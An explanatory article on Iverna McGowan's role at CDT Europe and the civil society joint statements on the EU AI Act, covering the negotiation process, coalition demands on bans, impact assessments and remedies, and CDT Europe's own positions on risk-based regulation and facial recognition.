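# Iverna McGowan, CDT Europe and the civil society statements on the EU AI Act

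## Who is Iverna McGowan, and how was the AI Act negotiated?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. In the years between, human rights and digital rights organisations published joint statements asking for stronger protection of fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to social security. Iverna McGowan, an Irish human rights advocate, directed CDT Europe, which was active in that debate. CDT Europe is the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation based in Washington, D.C. It signed some of the joint statements but is not on the published signature lists of others.

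### McGowan and CDT Europe

McGowan came to technology policy from general human rights work. She served in the human rights unit of the Irish foreign ministry and later spent seven years at Amnesty International's European Institutions Office in Brussels, as advocacy director for Europe and executive director. In 2016 she accepted a European civil rights prize on behalf of her team for its court cases under the EU's race equality law. Amnesty International (2018) announced in September 2018 that she was leaving. According to her OECD speaker biography, *Iverna McGowan*, she then became a senior adviser at the European regional office of the UN human rights office (OHCHR), where she led work on protecting people's freedom to organise and speak online.

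She moved to CDT in 2020. CPDP's *Iverna McGowan*, a conference biography, credits her with founding the office and directing it until 2024. "Founding" could mislead, because CDT had staff in Brussels before her. A speaker page of the Charles Koch Institute lists Jens-Henrik Jeppesen as head of CDT's European office, and CDT's annual report for 2020, *Bridging the Divide* (2021), says that CDT "appointed" McGowan. The legal body, though, was probably new. CDT Europe is a non-profit association under Belgian law with its own board, and CDT Europe's *Europe Office* gives 2020 as its first year of full operation. CDT's *Advancing Democratic Values in a Digital World* (2020), a leaflet from that October, already lists McGowan as the association's director.

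After CDT she returned to OHCHR. She is now Tech & Human Rights Advisor there, according to the CPDP biography and an undated UN interview, UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*. Asha Allen, previously deputy director of CDT Europe, now runs the Brussels office, according to MFRR's *Asha Allen*.

CDT describes its staff as advocates, lawyers and technologists. In 2020 its Brussels office listed artificial intelligence as one of its five subjects, along with data protection, government surveillance, net neutrality and the liability of online platforms for what their users post. The office follows draft EU laws through the institutions, presses for changes, and exchanges technical knowledge with other civil society groups. During the AI Act negotiations it also published a bulletin on their progress. By February 2025, CDT Europe had organised its work into three programmes,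 with AI under "Equity & Data" (CDT Europe, 2025).

CDT Europe and its parent in Washington have different funding rules, which matters for a group that lobbies on technology law. In 2020 the Washington organisation received 48% of its income from foundations, 39% from corporations and 11% from an annual gala, whose main sponsors included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Google was also in the top band of donors, at $500,000 or more. CDT Europe says it accepts no donations from private companies. For 2022 it thanked five philanthropic funders: the Open Society Foundations, Civitates, the European AI & Society Fund, Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation. That list gives no amounts, and the rule covers only gifts to the Brussels association.

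### From proposal to law

Only the European Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. It set out its ideas in a White Paper in February 2020, on which anyone could comment, and published the full text on 21 April 2021 as the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The text then went to the Council and Parliament, which worked on it separately for two years. Outsiders could see much more of Parliament's work than of the Council's.

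In the Council, officials from the national governments met in a working party on telecommunications. On 12 October 2021 the Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months, asked them for written comments on the first 29 articles within two weeks. Eighteen governments replied, and the Presidency used their replies to draft a first partial compromise, according to the Council of the EU's introduction to that draft. The comments circulated in a restricted working paper, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The Council made part of that paper public on 25 January 2022, three months after the deadline for comments. By then the Presidency had already written its draft. At this stage, an organisation that wanted to change a government's position needed contacts in the national ministries or an official in the working party who would talk. The governments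 agreed their common position, the general approach, on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

Parliament gave two committees a joint lead: Internal Market, represented by Brando Benifei, and Civil Liberties, represented by Dragoș Tudorache. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed the choice in *Three proposals to strengthen the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* as a sign that the law was about people's rights as well as the internal market. The joint lead also gave rights groups a committee whose brief was civil liberties. Parliament held a public hearing and made members' amendments public, and campaigners could send members draft amendments to table. The full Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023.

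The first trilogue took place the same day. Trilogues are closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of a law. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe’s AI Bulletin*, called the June session a "handshake" meeting and listed further meetings on 18 July, 3 October and 26 October, with Spain leading for the Council. Staff were to hold as many as 13 technical meetings on details over the summer. The negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023. The EU formally adopted the law in spring 2024, according to the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung in *The European Union’s AI Act*. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024, and the EU published it in its Official Journal on 12 July.

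### Why the trilogues were the hardest stage to follow

Negotiators in a trilogue work from a four-column table. According to ClientEarth's *Briefing on transparency in trilogues*, the first three columns contain the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position, and the fourth contains the compromise wording. Only the fourth column offers new information, since the content of the others is available elsewhere. The scholarly article *Transparency and trilogues* describes the table as the only record of progress that the institutions draft together. Without a recent copy, a campaigner cannot tell which demands the negotiators have already traded away, and therefore where a letter or a phone call would still help.

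Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, asked Parliament for the latest four-column table on the AI Act and the draft agenda (Vranken, 2023, *Trilogue AI Act*). Parliament registered his request on 19 July 2023, the day after the second trilogue. It referred him to a table dated 23 June, already public on a committee web page, and to a report to the committee on the first meeting, then closed the case. The table dated from nine days after the handshake meeting, before most of the bargaining, so it can have held little beyond the opening positions.

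In the same month the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on Parliament to publish these tables without waiting for requests. Four organisations, among them Corporate Europe Observatory and the German transparency group FragDenStaat, had made the complaint that led to this decision. FragDenStaat's *EU Ombudsman condemns EU Parliament for delayed FOI responses* (2023) traces the dispute to the talks on an earlier law, the Digital Markets Act, in February 2022. Campaigners later handed Parliament a petition against trilogue secrecy with over 17,100 signatures. Vranken argued at the time, in a statement from Corporate Europe Observatory, that only well-connected and well-funded lobbyists gain from closed talks, citing the AI Act as his example.

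The institutions follow this practice because negotiators fear that publicity slows compromise, and *Transparency and trilogues* notes that scholars still dispute the benefits of openness. Still, Vranken's point about connections seems right, though it applies to some rights groups too. CDT Europe's July 2023 bulletin reported which subjects the technical meetings had covered, and it passed on indications that the Council might accept a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. A small anti-poverty group elsewhere in Europe would have found it much harder to learn such things during the talks than a Brussels office that specialised in EU technology law.

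Little has changed since. In *Public access to documents*, its report covering 2022 to 2024, the European Parliament was still asking for trilogue tables, agendas and minutes to be open. When the institutions negotiated changes to the AI Act in April 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, readers learned of the first points of agreement from Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*, which drew on a four-column table the news agency had managed to consult.

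### How the Commission sorted AI systems

The text under negotiation drew more on product safety law than on human rights law. Smuha and Yeung, who had both worked with the Commission's earlier expert group on AI, trace its method to the EU's rules for goods such as toys and medical devices, under which the maker checks the product against a set of requirements and may then sell it anywhere in the single market. The Commission applied that method to software and made the requirements depend on the software's purpose.

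A short list of prohibited practices came at the top. Public authorities could not score people's "trustworthiness" in one part of life and punish them for it in an unrelated one. In public spaces, police could not use real-time remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. The Commission included exceptions to the police ban for finding missing children, preventing terrorist attacks and identifying suspects in crimes that carry a sentence of three years or more. Human Rights Watch called that range of exceptions troublingly broad in *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net*, a detailed analysis of the proposal.

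Most of the proposal dealt with high-risk systems, which companies could sell only under strict requirements. Some of these were safety parts of products that already needed a check before sale. The rest were for uses in eight areas listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, policing, border control and public benefits. Lighter rules, mainly a duty to tell people what they were dealing with, applied to deepfakes, emotion recognition and software that sorts people into groups by their bodily features. All other AI systems had no new obligations. The final Act keeps this structure and adds separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

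### A benefits office buys a ranking tool

Until 2020, the Dutch government used a system called SyRI to rank benefit claimants by how likely they were to be committing fraud. SyRI calculated risk scores from records on employment, debt, education and housing, and the government used it mostly on low-income neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI violated the right to privacy because people could not challenge their scores when the algorithm was secret.

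Under the Commission's proposal, a tool like this would count as high-risk, and the company that developed it would be the "provider", which would bear nearly all the duties. It would have to manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias and gaps, keep technical documentation, and design the software so that a person could oversee it and correct its errors. For most benefits software, the provider would assess its own system, with no outside inspection required, then sign a declaration of conformity and put the product on the market.

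The benefits office would be the "user", which the final Act calls the "deployer". Its duties were much lighter than the provider's. It mainly had to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system while using it. Human Rights Watch pointed out that if the office wrote the same software itself instead of buying it, it would become a provider and carry the full set of obligations, even though claimants would face the same ranking.

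The Commission assumed that whoever builds a system is best placed to foresee and prevent the harm it does. That is plausible for some harms, since a developer can test whether a score is less accurate for one group than for another. But the office using the system decides whom to rank, how high a score triggers an investigation, and whether payments stop during the investigation. In an example from Human Rights Watch, Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to predict job seekers' prospects and cut back its support for those with low scores. Researchers found that the algorithm gave lower scores to women over 30, migrants and people with disabilities. One study traced the scheme partly to budget pressure. Better training data might have made the predictions fairer, but it would not have changed the decision to give less help to people with low scores.

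The Commission's proposal gave benefit claimants few ways to challenge the use of AI systems. As Human Rights Watch read it, the planned public database of high-risk systems might show that an Irish company was selling fraud-scoring software in France, but not which French agencies were using it. Someone who lost benefits because of a software error had no right to complain to the regulator and no direct claim against the provider. Smuha and Yeung likewise criticise the whole proposal for giving no rights to the people subjected to AI systems. Yet these people have little power of their own to push back. The legislators later wrote in *Recital 58* of the final Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that benefit claimants typically depend on these payments and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority that grants them.

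Governments also saw problems with the split, though not always the same ones. Belgium asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier would be responsible for reducing a system's risks, in restricted comments from late 2021 that the civil liberties group Statewatch has put online (Council of the EU, 2021). It worried that companies might use contracts to push all the responsibility onto the user. Human Rights Watch wanted the law itself to give the user more duties. It proposed that an authority carry out and publish a human rights impact assessment before it buys or deploys a high-risk system, and that it consult equality bodies and the people the system would affect.

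## What did the joint statements demand, and which did CDT Europe sign?

Human Rights Watch published its analysis in early November 2021, calling for users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a joint statement dated 30 November 2021, included the same demand. Human Rights Watch signed it with more than a hundred other organisations. The statement is the most detailed of at least twelve joint texts on the proposal that rights groups sent to the EU institutions by December 2023. The coalition behind these texts had no fixed membership, so each has its own drafters and signatories.

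European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, coordinated the 2021 statement, according to Computer Weekly's *Over 100 civil society groups call for changes to EU AI Act*. Nine other organisations helped to draft it. Of these, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Bits of Freedom, epicenter.works and the Panoptykon Foundation work on digital rights, and Fair Trials works on criminal justice. The others were the European Disability Forum; PICUM, a platform of groups that support undocumented migrants; and ANEC, which represents consumers in the writing of technical standards.

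Sources differ on the number of signatories, apparently because organisations kept joining. The text mentions 114. The European Disability Forum's press release from the same day, *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights* (2021), gives 115. Amnesty International's copy of *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) ends with 120 numbered names. *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), on EDRi's website, lists the same 120 and four more, for a total of 124, although the coalition's later letters give 123. CDT Europe is on neither list, though the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a separate organisation with a similar name, is on both.

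### The nine goals of 2021

The signatories first objected that the law would become outdated. The proposal assigned systems to risk levels in advance, although the risk also depends on where and how someone uses a system. The Commission could add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, but only within the eight existing areas. It could not extend the list of banned practices or the list of limited-risk systems, which have lighter transparency duties. The signatories wanted one procedure for updating all three lists, criteria for deciding what belongs on the banned and limited-risk lists, and healthcare and insurance added as high-risk areas.

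That procedure would have let the Commission ban a new practice without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objected. This is in some tension with another of the nine goals, in which the same organisations insisted that political decisions should stay with the legislators.

Their second goal was a longer and stricter list of bans. The proposal prohibited manipulative systems only if they were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The signatories wanted to delete that condition because they regarded an attack on a person's autonomy as harm in itself. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people covered only age and disability, and they asked to add poverty, migration status and other characteristics. They wanted the ban on social scoring to bind private companies as well as public authorities.

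They also proposed new bans:

- emotion recognition, meaning software that claims to infer feelings or mental states from a person's body or behaviour;
- biometric categorisation, which sorts people by bodily data, when it takes place in public spaces or uses protected characteristics such as ethnicity;
- "AI physiognomy", which guesses someone's character, politics or religion from data about their body;
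- predictions by police and criminal justice authorities about who will commit crimes;
- profiling in immigration enforcement that restricts the right to seek asylum or makes procedures unfair.

The signatories asked for a ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) without exceptions, covering companies as well as police, and searches of recorded footage as well as live video. The coalition argued this at greater length in ARTICLE 19's *Will you prohibit biometric mass surveillance in the AI Act* (2022), a letter to members of Parliament dated 10 May and signed by 53 organisations. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis noted that the letter was part of the Reclaim Your Face campaign. The organisations argued that cameras able to identify anyone in a public place end anonymity for everyone there and frighten people away from protests. They cited China's persecution of the Uyghurs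 and the suppression of protesters in Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong.

The letter also contained a legal argument that shaped the coalition's later tactics. The organisations argued that EU data protection law already prohibited many uses of face recognition in public. A narrow ban with many exceptions could be worse than no ban, they argued, because it would give police a legal basis for things they were not allowed to do. The organisations did not object to unlocking a phone with one's face or using an automatic passport gate. They used "remote" to mean cameras installed at a distance that can scan many people, some of whom may not know it.

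*EU policymakers* (2023), a September statement cited here from Amnesty International's copy, makes the clearest case for banning predictive policing. Its signatories argued that police data record past discrimination, so software built on those data will send officers back to the communities they already watch most closely. They claimed that this would happen with every such system. Their evidence about existing systems cannot prove that claim, but it does cast doubt on whether developers could solve the problem by adjusting the software.

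#### Duties on the organisations that use AI

The third goal concerned how to divide duties between providers and deployers. A provider checks its product before sale, when it cannot know how every customer will use it. The signatories therefore wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before each new use. The deployer would identify the groups likely to be affected, then assess the effects on their rights, on access for people with disabilities, on the environment and on the wider public interest. It would also have to verify that the system complied with the Act.

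The proposal required only providers to register in the EU's planned public database. The signatories wanted deployers to register each use of a system there as well, and to give its purpose, the people affected and the findings of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). They also wanted deployers to notify the people affected. The proposal required such notices for some lower-risk systems, such as deepfakes, but had no general requirement for high-risk ones, a gap the signatories called incoherent.

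The fifth goal was to let people act on this information. The signatories proposed a right not to be subject to systems that break the Act or pose an unacceptable risk, and a right to a clear explanation of any decision made with the help of AI. People whose rights were infringed would be able to seek a remedy, individually or as a group. Public interest organisations would be able to complain to the national supervisory authority, which would have to investigate.

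These demands depended on one another. If a benefits office ranked claimants by their risk of fraud, a claimant could follow a link in her notice to the database, read the office's assessment, and see that it overlooked people with irregular incomes. She could then ask for an explanation of her score and take it to an anti-poverty group, which could file a complaint. Without the notice she might never learn that software was involved, and without the complaint procedure she could do little with the assessment. Sarah Chander, a senior policy adviser at EDRi, told Computer Weekly that the minimum was wider bans, impact assessments by deployers, and redress.

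#### Accessibility, energy use, standards and enforcement

The remaining goals received less attention in later campaigns. The signatories wanted binding accessibility requirements for all AI systems, whereas the proposal only encouraged voluntary codes. They also wanted information on the energy and other resources that AI systems consume to be made public. They objected that the proposal left questions such as how to reduce bias to European standards bodies, which they described as opaque private organisations dominated by industry. They wanted those bodies to settle only technical matters.

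Under the last goal, the signatories objected that the proposal exempted the EU's large migration databases and did not protect people outside the EU from systems that EU companies supplied or used there. The Commission expected each member state to need 1 to 25 full-time staff for supervision, which the signatories considered far too few.

### New objections to the Council's draft

The coalition next opposed changes that the governments were making. On 17 October 2022, a group of organisations wrote to Ivan Bartoš, a minister from Czechia, which then chaired the Council, and to his counterparts in the other member states. The letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*, repeated much of the 2021 list and added objections to the Council's draft.

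The Council wanted to define AI as only those systems with some autonomy that used machine learning or approaches based on logic and knowledge. The organisations warned that this definition could exclude simple tools that do serious damage. They gave the example of SyRI, the Dutch fraud-ranking system, which they described as a spreadsheet and a script. They also opposed an exemption for national security and a new test for deciding which systems were high-risk. Both issues became central to the campaign in 2023.

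A statement on migration followed on 6 December 2022, the day the Council agreed its general approach. EDRi, Access Now, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab at York University drafted it, and 195 organisations and individuals backed it, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls for the EU AI act to better protect people* (2022). Amnesty International's copy of *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* (2022) contains more detailed demands for border authorities than the 2021 text.

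The signatories wanted to ban forecasts used to stop people from reaching Europe, because these could keep refugees from claiming asylum. Forecasts used to plan reception places would remain legal but count as high-risk, since an error could leave a country unprepared for new arrivals. The signatories also asked for bans on AI "lie detectors" and on RBI at borders and around detention centres. Handheld fingerprint scanners and surveillance drones would count as high-risk. They criticised the exemption for EU migration databases, which are designed to hold over 300 million records, as a double standard based on migration status.

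### The trilogue campaign of 2023

By spring 2023 the coalition had condensed its demands. Its statement to Parliament that April (Amnesty International's copy of *European Parliament*, 2023) listed 14 drafters and 76 names, and grouped the demands under three headings: rights for affected people, accountability for deployers, and bans. It called for individuals to be able to complain directly to a national authority, whereas the 2021 text had proposed a complaint procedure only for public interest organisations.

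The trilogue statement of 12 July 2023 kept most of this. Thirteen organisations drafted it, again including EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023) reports that the organisation signed it along with 149 others. That number is slightly too high, since the list of signatories includes at least two organisations twice. Amnesty International's copy of *EU Trilogues* opens by asking for an Act that "puts people and fundamental rights first". A letter from that October has a similar phrase, but none of these statements is titled "puts people first".

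The July list omits several requests from 2021, including updatable risk lists, figures on energy use and limits on the role of standards bodies. The coalition concentrated instead on what Parliament and the Council had proposed. It also asked for clear duties on providers of general-purpose AI, so that the original developers could not leave the burden to smaller companies building on their models.

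#### Who decides whether a system is high-risk?

Under the Commission's proposal, any system intended for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The Council and Parliament each added a condition to Article 6. The Council excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament included only systems that posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and let the provider make the first judgment.

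On 7 September 2023 EDRi, Access Now and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, published a joint statement on this point alone. EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023) says it had over 115 signatories. The three organisations wanted legislators to restore the Commission's version, arguing that companies could exempt themselves from the rules, that countries would interpret the test differently, and that careful developers would lose out to unscrupulous ones.

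The claim that a company could decide "unilaterally" overstated what Parliament's version allowed. According to a note in Amnesty International's copy of *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), a provider that considered its system safe would have to notify an authority, which would have three months to respond. The authority could also penalise a provider that put a misclassified system on the market, as Ceraulo and Reis explained in July. The objection about enforcement still applied, because an authority with few staff might not be able to examine many notifications in three months.

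The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), the European Civic Forum and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law drafted and coordinated the rule of law letter of 28 September 2023, which more than 60 organisations signed, according to the European Civic Forum's *The AI Act must protect the Rule of Law* (2023). The signatories pointed out that once a provider declared its product outside the high-risk category, its customers' duties would disappear too. A benefits office that bought the ranking tool would not have to carry out an impact assessment, however it used the scores.

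#### National security and police

The Council had also excluded systems developed or used for national security from the whole Act. *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* accepted that national security can sometimes justify limits on rights, but it objected to a blanket exemption because the EU has no agreed definition of the term and a government could stretch it. Amnesty International's copy of the letter gives the example of Pegasus, spyware that some EU countries had used against journalists and opposition politicians. The letter asked for a case-by-case test under EU fundamental rights law. Its two other demands were the return of the original Article 6 and FRIAs for all high-risk systems, including those of the police, with the results made public.

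The 20 September statement on police technology was broader. EDRi coordinated it, according to Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations*. Its signatories repeated the call for bans, then went through the draft article by article and listed the exemptions from registration and human oversight that they wanted negotiators to reject. They also wanted to stop companies from exporting systems banned in the EU. EDRi's *EU lawmakers must regulate the harmful use of tech by law enforcement* (2023) attributes the text to 115 organisations, but the list of signatories includes individual academics.

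Smaller groups then wrote to each side in the negotiations. On 23 October, twelve organisations urged Parliament's negotiators, Benifei and Tudorache, to defend Parliament's bans and its FRIA requirement. In Amnesty International's copy of *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), they warned that a deal without these protections would make two and a half years of work worthless. On 29 November, another group addressed the governments in Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), repeating the May 2022 argument that partial bans would legitimise the worst practices.

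The last letter, "Do not trade away our rights!" (EDRi, *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators*, 2023), went to all three institutions on 8 December 2023, during the final trilogue. Seventy organisations and 34 individual experts signed it, including Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. The signatories asked lawmakers to reject what they said the governments were pressing for: predictive policing, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition by police and border authorities, mass biometric surveillance, and secrecy about how police use AI. They did not list amendments. They also said that such tools do not keep people safe, but did not set out the evidence in the letter.

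### Where CDT Europe's name appears

| Date | Text | Drafters or coordinators | CDT Europe on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2021 | Statement on fundamental rights | EDRi and nine others | No |
| 10 May 2022 | Letter on biometric identification | Reclaim Your Face campaign | No |
| 17 October 2022 | Letter to the Czech presidency | Unstated | No |
| 6 December 2022 | Statement on migration | EDRi, Access Now, PICUM, Refugee Law Lab | CDT, office unclear |
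| April 2023 | Statement to Parliament | EDRi and 13 others | No |
| 12 July 2023 | Trilogue statement | EDRi and 12 others | No |
| 7 September 2023 | Statement on Article 6 | EDRi, Access Now, BEUC (publishers) | No |
| 20 September 2023 | Statement on police technology | EDRi | No |
| 28 September 2023 | Rule of law letter | Liberties, European Civic Forum, European Center for Not-for-Profit Law | Yes |
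| 23 October 2023 | Letter to Parliament's negotiators | Unstated | No |
| 29 November 2023 | Letter to the Council | Unstated | No |
| 8 December 2023 | "Do not trade away our rights!" | Unstated | Yes |

CDT Europe is not named as a drafter or coordinator of any of these texts, and McGowan is not among the individual signatories. The December 2023 letter lists both "Centre for Democracy & Technology, Europe" and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, so the two cannot be confused there.

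It is unclear whether CDT's Washington or Brussels office signed the migration statement. The list of signatories includes "Centre for Democracy & Technology, International". Each name on the list comes with a country or region, so "International" probably describes where the organisation works, not which office signed.

Two of the absences are also slightly uncertain because sources differ by one on the number of signatories. AlgorithmWatch's copy of the October 2022 letter has eleven names, while the European Disability Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Act needs to protect human rights* counts twelve. Access Now's copy of the November 2023 letter has fifteen, while EDRi's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) counts sixteen.

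CDT Europe did not explain these choices in its bulletins of July and September 2023. In July, Ceraulo and Reis credited pressure from civil society for Parliament's requirement for fundamental rights impact assessments, but mentioned no joint statement. The September issue of *EU Tech Policy Brief* (Reis and Ceraulo, 2023) mentions none either. It shows that CDT Europe wanted to prohibit mass surveillance and strictly regulate other uses of biometric technology, which was a narrower position than the coalition's complete ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces.

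That difference does not explain the whole record. Neither letter that CDT Europe signed demands the complete ban, but CDT Europe is also not among the signatories of the Article 6 statement, which does not mention biometrics. A missing signature is also weak evidence of disagreement. The 2021 statement ends with a note that it sets out only a baseline, and that some signatories hold more specific or more extensive positions.

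## What did McGowan and CDT Europe argue in their own name?

CDT Europe published its own papers on the AI Act alongside the joint letters, and these papers are a better guide to its position than the letters' lists of signatories. Hardly any of them carry McGowan's name. The February 2023 briefing on face recognition has no named author, and Ceraulo and Reis co-wrote the bulletins of June and July 2023. McGowan was director throughout and presumably agreed with the arguments, but they were made in CDT Europe's name.

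### McGowan's own statements

McGowan did comment on AI in the press in 2023, but about the Gulf. In September, Reis and Ceraulo reported her telling the Financial Times that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were buying AI chips, already targeted journalists and human rights defenders. She said AI could "turbocharge unlawful surveillance" there. She also wanted civil society to have a formal role in overseeing enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

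She also gave feedback on another rights group's position paper about the Act. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2021) thanked her and five others, including Sarah Chander of EDRi, for commenting at short notice, but the acknowledgement doesn't describe her advice.

McGowan gave her fullest published views on AI in the UN interview after she left CDT. She told UNRIC that predictive policing and biometric recognition can harm minorities most, and that automated benefits systems can exclude people at risk. She said that people who do not know AI played a part in a decision may not think to challenge it, and so lose the chance of a remedy. She also wanted public participation to be a basic requirement when governments regulate AI. She was speaking as a UN adviser, so the interview does not show what she told EU negotiators, but CDT Europe had made much the same points since 2021.

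### Rights and risks

CDT Europe's main complaint about the AI Act was that it regulated by risk rather than by rights. Under its risk levels, a use of AI that the legislators had not listed brought no new duties, whatever its effect on people's rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the usual example of a rights-based law, and the law review article *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* treats the AI Act as a move away from that model.

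Biometric data illustrate the difference. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) explains that the GDPR prohibits processing such data in principle but allows it in specific circumstances, so whoever runs a system has to show that an exception applies. The AI Act instead allows a practice unless it is on the list of bans.

CDT Europe still accepted that a risk-based approach helps to pick out the uses of AI that need more regulation, but it wanted a more careful analysis of risk. It took this position in May 2021, a month after the Commission published its proposal, in response to a consultation by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU that was considering a legal framework for AI. CDT Europe proposed three factors: how likely a use is, how large its effects are, and whether people can avoid it. A job applicant, for example, has little choice about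 the employer's recruitment software. By that test, a tool for ranking benefit claimants is high-risk even if it is accurate, because claimants cannot use another benefits office.

A system's purpose could also change its risk level. Recommending songs might be low-risk, the office wrote, but a music app that analysed speech to detect its users' emotions or gender would be high-risk. The office wanted governments to consult widely before assigning uses to categories, and to pay for the involvement of the groups most likely to be harmed.

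Because risk levels are based on predictions, the office also wanted checks on what systems did in practice. It proposed human rights impact assessments after deployment, with the results used in later decisions about risk. It also proposed that independent experts audit systems for discrimination under rules set by the state. An equality body might investigate whether a government department was allocating benefits unfairly. Researchers and civil society groups would have access to data under privacy protections.

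The office sent the Commission a separate submission on the draft Act. According to the office's later summary, the submission welcomed the proposal but criticised its lack of a rights-based approach and its broad exceptions for police. In July 2023, Ceraulo and Reis wrote that CDT Europe had "consistently cautioned against the limitations" of regulating by risk. That description is fair if "limitations" is not taken to mean outright rejection. Access Now went further in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, and the coalition's November 2021 statement, in Statewatch's copy, called the risk-based approach "dysfunctional" in its current form.

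CDT Europe also thought existing rights-based law was not enough. It told the Council of Europe that the GDPR relies on individual consent, although people often do not understand what they are agreeing to. The GDPR lets them have their data deleted, but removing particular data from a trained model is hard. A law built around individuals is also poorly suited to dealing with algorithms that harm whole groups.

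Scholars still disagree about how to classify the Act. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, sees fundamental rights as central to its risk-based framework. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, warn against taking the EU's language of rights at face value. Both can be partly right, because a law can refer to fundamental rights throughout and still give individuals few rights they can use. CDT Europe's specific requests are therefore more informative than the label given to the Act.

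### What the office wanted to add

**The definition of AI.** Like the coalition, CDT Europe opposed a narrow definition. In 2021 it wanted to include predictive systems that only inform a human decision, and even some that make no recommendation, such as software that extracts information from CVs without ranking the candidates. If the software misses a qualification, the recruiter relies on a faulty summary. CDT Europe also thought a definition could be too broad, since one based only on effects might cover decisions that people make without a computer.

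In July 2023 CDT Europe criticised both the Council's definition of AI and Parliament's broader one, which covered machine-based systems with varying degrees of autonomy. Ceraulo and Reis wrote that both used vague language that could create dangerous loopholes, and that CDT Europe was working on a better version. They did not name a system that either definition would exclude, so their criticism of Parliament's broad wording is hard to assess.

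CDT Europe supported Parliament's requirement for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs), which the coalition had also demanded. It argued that public bodies and companies would become more accountable if they had to identify effects on rights and plan how to reduce them. The 2021 submission had stressed assessments after deployment, which serve a different purpose. A benefits office can predict before launch that people with irregular incomes might get worse scores, but it needs records from after launch to check whether they did.

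**Remedies.** In its 2021 submission, the office said the current problem with automated decisions was the lack of effective remedies. It cited CDT's research on algorithms that decide on disability benefits, which people with first-hand knowledge said were often reducing or denying support. The office called for mandatory transparency and better explanations. It also wanted responsibility to fall on the people who made the decision or, where the system acted by itself, on those who selected or deployed it. The Commission's draft put most duties on the provider.

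In their June 2023 bulletin, Ceraulo and Reis urged the Council to add penalties and to let individuals complain to a national authority when an AI system infringes their rights. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights*, the coalition wanted the same right to complain and also a right to representation, which the bulletin does not mention.

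**Technical standards.** Some biometric systems would need an outside inspection before sale, based on standards that the Commission had asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. CDT Europe's February 2023 briefing, *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech*, warned that public interest and human rights groups have difficulty getting into the forums where experts draft such standards. The briefing made no specific proposal for opening up these forums. In 2021, the coalition had proposed limiting the standards bodies to technical matters.

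### Two kinds of face recognition

CDT Europe made its most detailed argument about police use of face recognition. In 2021 it had suggested only that governments consider a moratorium until safeguards existed. It pointed to Russia, where the authorities were using the technology to find and arrest people who had attended protests, including peaceful ones. By February 2023 it wanted an outright ban on one kind of use.

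The Commission's proposed ban on police use covered real-time identification but not identification from recordings. CDT Europe called that line arbitrary because police could store images of everyone in a crowd, run the software afterwards and get the same names. The proposal also left live face recognition in homes and offices outside the ban, and CDT Europe saw no good reason to treat public and private places differently.

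CDT Europe proposed distinguishing uses of facial recognition by whose faces the software checks. In untargeted use, the software scans all the faces in view, live or recorded, for matches with a watchlist or other database. In targeted use, a person selects one face and the software tries to match it to a database to identify it. CDT Europe argued that a targeted search can never be fully real-time, because someone has to choose the face first, though an officer who photographs a suspect in the street can get a result almost at once.

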